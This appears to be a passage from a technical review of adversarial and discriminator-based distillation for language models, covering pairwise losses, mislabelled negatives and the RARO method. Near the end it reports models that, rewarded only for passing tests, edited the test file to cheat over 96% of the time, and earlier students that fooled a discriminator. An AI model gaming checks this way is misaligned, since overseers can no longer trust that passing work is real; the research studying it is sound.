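Other systems store responses for longer. *Right in the Right Way* uses two stores, one of recent responses and one of responses sampled evenly from the whole run so far. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, kept every past answer and observed the forgetting directly when they trained without this store. The student cycled through tricks that temporarily fooled the discriminator, whose reward began to swing wildly after about 300 steps and eventually stopped providing useful feedback.

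### What a pairwise loss changes

The Bradley–Terry loss leads to almost the same ideal score as an ordinary discriminator. Take two possible responses to a prompt, A and B, and let $\tau$ be the teacher's probability of writing each and $q$ the probability among the negatives. The two orders in which they can meet contribute

$$-\tau_A q_B \log\sigma(d) - \tau_B q_A \log\sigma(-d), \qquad d = D_A - D_B ,$$

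to the loss. By the same calculation as for the ordinary discriminator, the minimum is at $\sigma(d) = \tau_A q_B / (\tau_A q_B + \tau_B q_A)$, so

$$d = \log\frac{\tau_A}{q_A} - \log\frac{\tau_B}{q_B} .$$

The ideal score is therefore $\log(\tau/q)$ plus a constant that can vary by prompt. If the teacher writes A 80% of the time and the student 20%, and both otherwise write B, the ideal gap between A and B is 2.77. Mixing the student's responses with an equal number of old ones, half A and half B, shrinks the gap to 2.01. GRPO's standardisation would undo that change if A and B were the only possible responses, but with more kinds of response the gaps shrink unevenly and the advantages change.

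Because the constant can take any value, the discriminator doesn't have to learn how high scores should be for each prompt. Pairing also makes each prompt appear equally often with teacher and student responses, so the discriminator can't separate the two by the prompt's wording, as LangGoalIRL's discriminator did with generated instructions. In Ye and colleagues' test, the 3B student scored 48.9 on LMSYS with the pairwise loss and 47.9 with an ordinary classification loss, which was barely above SeqKD's 47.5.

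However, the loss only trains the discriminator to rank the teacher above the student, while GRPO needs a ranking among the student's own responses. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the teacher's score and the average student score are fixed, the loss is lowest when all the student's responses score the same. For example, if the teacher scores 2, student scores of 0 and 2 give an average loss of 0.41, while scores of 1 and 1 give 0.31. An ordinary discriminator loss has this property too.

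Nearly equal scores are a problem because GRPO divides by their spread. Two responses that score 1.00 and 1.01 get advantages of −1 and 1, as if they had scored 0 and 2, so the student may learn from noise. Throughout a GAD run, about 8.5% of the groups of eight had a spread below 15% of the overall spread.

Cui and colleagues added a term to the discriminator's loss that pushes the scores in each group of responses towards a fixed bell-shaped distribution, and then stretched the larger score gaps before computing advantages. On LMSYS, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the 3B Qwen student scored 47.1 with SeqKD, 48.4 with GAD and 50.2 with this method. Forcing this distribution carries a risk, because eight equally good responses will still receive different scores, but the benefit was larger in these experiments.

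### Good responses labelled as negatives

The discriminator is trained to score the teacher's response above the student's even when the two are equally good. Such pairs are probably common. Ye and colleagues' 7B student finished within a point of its teacher's GPT-4o score, but in the persistent-negatives experiments GAD's discriminator identified the teacher's response in 89% of fresh pairs, averaged over training. Much of what it detects may be style that a judge doesn't penalize.

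Mislabelling does less harm in GAD than in AGILE, where a successful state loses its whole reward once its score falls to 0.5. GAD has no threshold, and lowering the scores of all eight responses equally has no effect on the student. Mislabelling harms the student when it changes the order of the scores. Suppose the teacher's answers to a question are 49% brief, 49% long and 2% wrong, while the student's are 80% brief, 18% long and 2% wrong.

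| Kind of answer | Teacher | Student | Ideal score, $\log(\tau/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 49% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Wrong | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Brief and correct | 49% | 80% | −0.49 |

The brief correct answer ranks below the wrong one because the student writes the brief answer too often. A real discriminator will not match the ideal one this closely, but training pushes it in the same direction.

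The best experimental evidence comes from methods without a discriminator. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other, without a separate reward model. Each pair contained a teacher response and one that the student had written before any training. Replacing the student's old responses with newer ones at step 100 lowered the 3B Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.5, and replacing them at step 200 lowered it to 47.8. Chen and colleagues think this happened because the improved student's responses were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's.

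Cai and colleagues' experiments show a similar pattern. One of their baselines ran three rounds of DPO on an arithmetic puzzle, always treating the expert's answer as better than the student's newest one. Accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.5% after the second and 32.2% after the third. The student started at about 40% accuracy, so roughly four in ten of its answers labeled worse were probably correct. The same baseline did not decline steadily on other tasks.

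SODA's results also cast doubt on the need for a discriminator. It matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, and took about 4 hours to train the 7B student, compared with 40 for GAD. The student can't exploit a frozen reward, because it never receives a reward for new responses. But SODA depends on the untrained student being clearly worse than the teacher. Chen and colleagues expect this to fail for students of around 72 billion parameters or more, and the largest they tested had 8 billion. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats feedback on the current student's responses as a requirement of on-policy distillation, which SODA deliberately gives up.

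### Correctness or resemblance

The ideal score $\log(\tau/q)$ has no term for correctness, so a correct answer scores well only if the teacher is more likely than the student to write it. Ye and colleagues did not measure correctness separately. They asked the judge for a single mark covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

Some of GAD's gain could come from response length, since a judge asked to reward detail may prefer longer responses. On LMSYS, the teacher averaged 329 tokens and SeqKD's students stayed close to that, while GAD's students averaged 372 to 439 tokens, which is 11% to 36% longer than the same models wrote before training. Ye and colleagues describe GAD as preserving the original model's lengths, which is roughly true on some test sets but not on LMSYS. Simple copying doesn't explain the gain, because SeqKD's student shared more short word sequences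 with the teacher than GAD's student did and still scored lower.

*Right in the Right Way* distinguishes more clearly between resembling expert examples and being correct. One of its tasks is fixing bugs in short programs, with human fixes as the expert examples. Training with the discriminator alone led the model to make small edits, as people do, but didn't raise the share of fixes that passed the tests. Multiplying the discriminator's score by the test result raised that share from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. Rewarding only passing the tests led the model to rewrite whole programs.

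In the same study's story-writing experiment, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on story length, and the model's stories alternated between long and short during training. Giving the discriminator only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone made training steadier. However, the designer then has to decide which features matter, which is part of the work a learned reward was meant to save.

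Rewarding resemblance to expert examples can help when the check is faulty. In another of the study's tasks, the model could pass by editing the test file instead of solving an arithmetic problem. Models rewarded only for passing cheated more than 96% of the time. Multiplying that reward by the discriminator's score cut cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the expert examples contained cheating. Once cheating became common, it probably helped the discriminator identify the model's responses.

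### Learning from expert answers without a checker

Cai and colleagues developed RARO for tasks that have expert answers but no automatic check. One language model acts as both policy and discriminator. As the policy, it reasons through a question and answers it. As the discriminator, it reads the expert's answer and the policy's answer without being told which is which, writes out its reasoning, and either says which one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.

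The tie option addresses the problem of good answers being labelled as negatives. On the mathematics task, the discriminator gets a reward of 1 for correctly identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it should declare a tie unless it is more than 55% confident. The policy gets 1 if the discriminator mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. An answer as good as the expert's can therefore consistently get 0.6.

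| Task and model | Before training | Fine-tuning on expert answers | RARO | Reward from a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic puzzle, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath mathematics, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems that beat the expert's, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On the puzzle, RARO did almost as well as training with a checker, and in mathematics it recovered a little over half of the checker's gain. Its results for correctness were much better than the bug-fixing discriminator's. Written reasoning seems to be part of the reason. Without it, the discriminator called everything a tie, and a smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%. Removing the tie option instead lowered accuracy to 38.6%, but each figure has a margin of about 1.9 points, so this smaller drop could be chance.

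The mathematics result is also easier to achieve than it looks. The expert answers were the dataset's known final answers, without the working. When the policy's answer agrees with the expert's, the natural verdict is a tie, which gives a reward of 0.6. When the answers differ, the policy's average reward is below 0.45 if the discriminator picks a winner only when its confidence exceeds 55%. Matching the expert's answer therefore earns a higher reward even if the discriminator is only slightly better than guessing at mathematics. When a question has one right answer, comparing the policy's answer with the expert's largely amounts to checking whether it is correct.

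Poetry has no checkable answer, so it is a better test of the method's purpose. The expert examples were published poems, and GPT-5 judged which of two poems was better overall. A win rate of 25% is a large improvement on 5.9%, but it reflects only GPT-5's judgment. Training was also less stable than on the other tasks, with rewards repeatedly rising and falling. On the puzzle, RARO needed more training steps than training with a checker, because the discriminator has to learn to judge answers before its rewards are useful.
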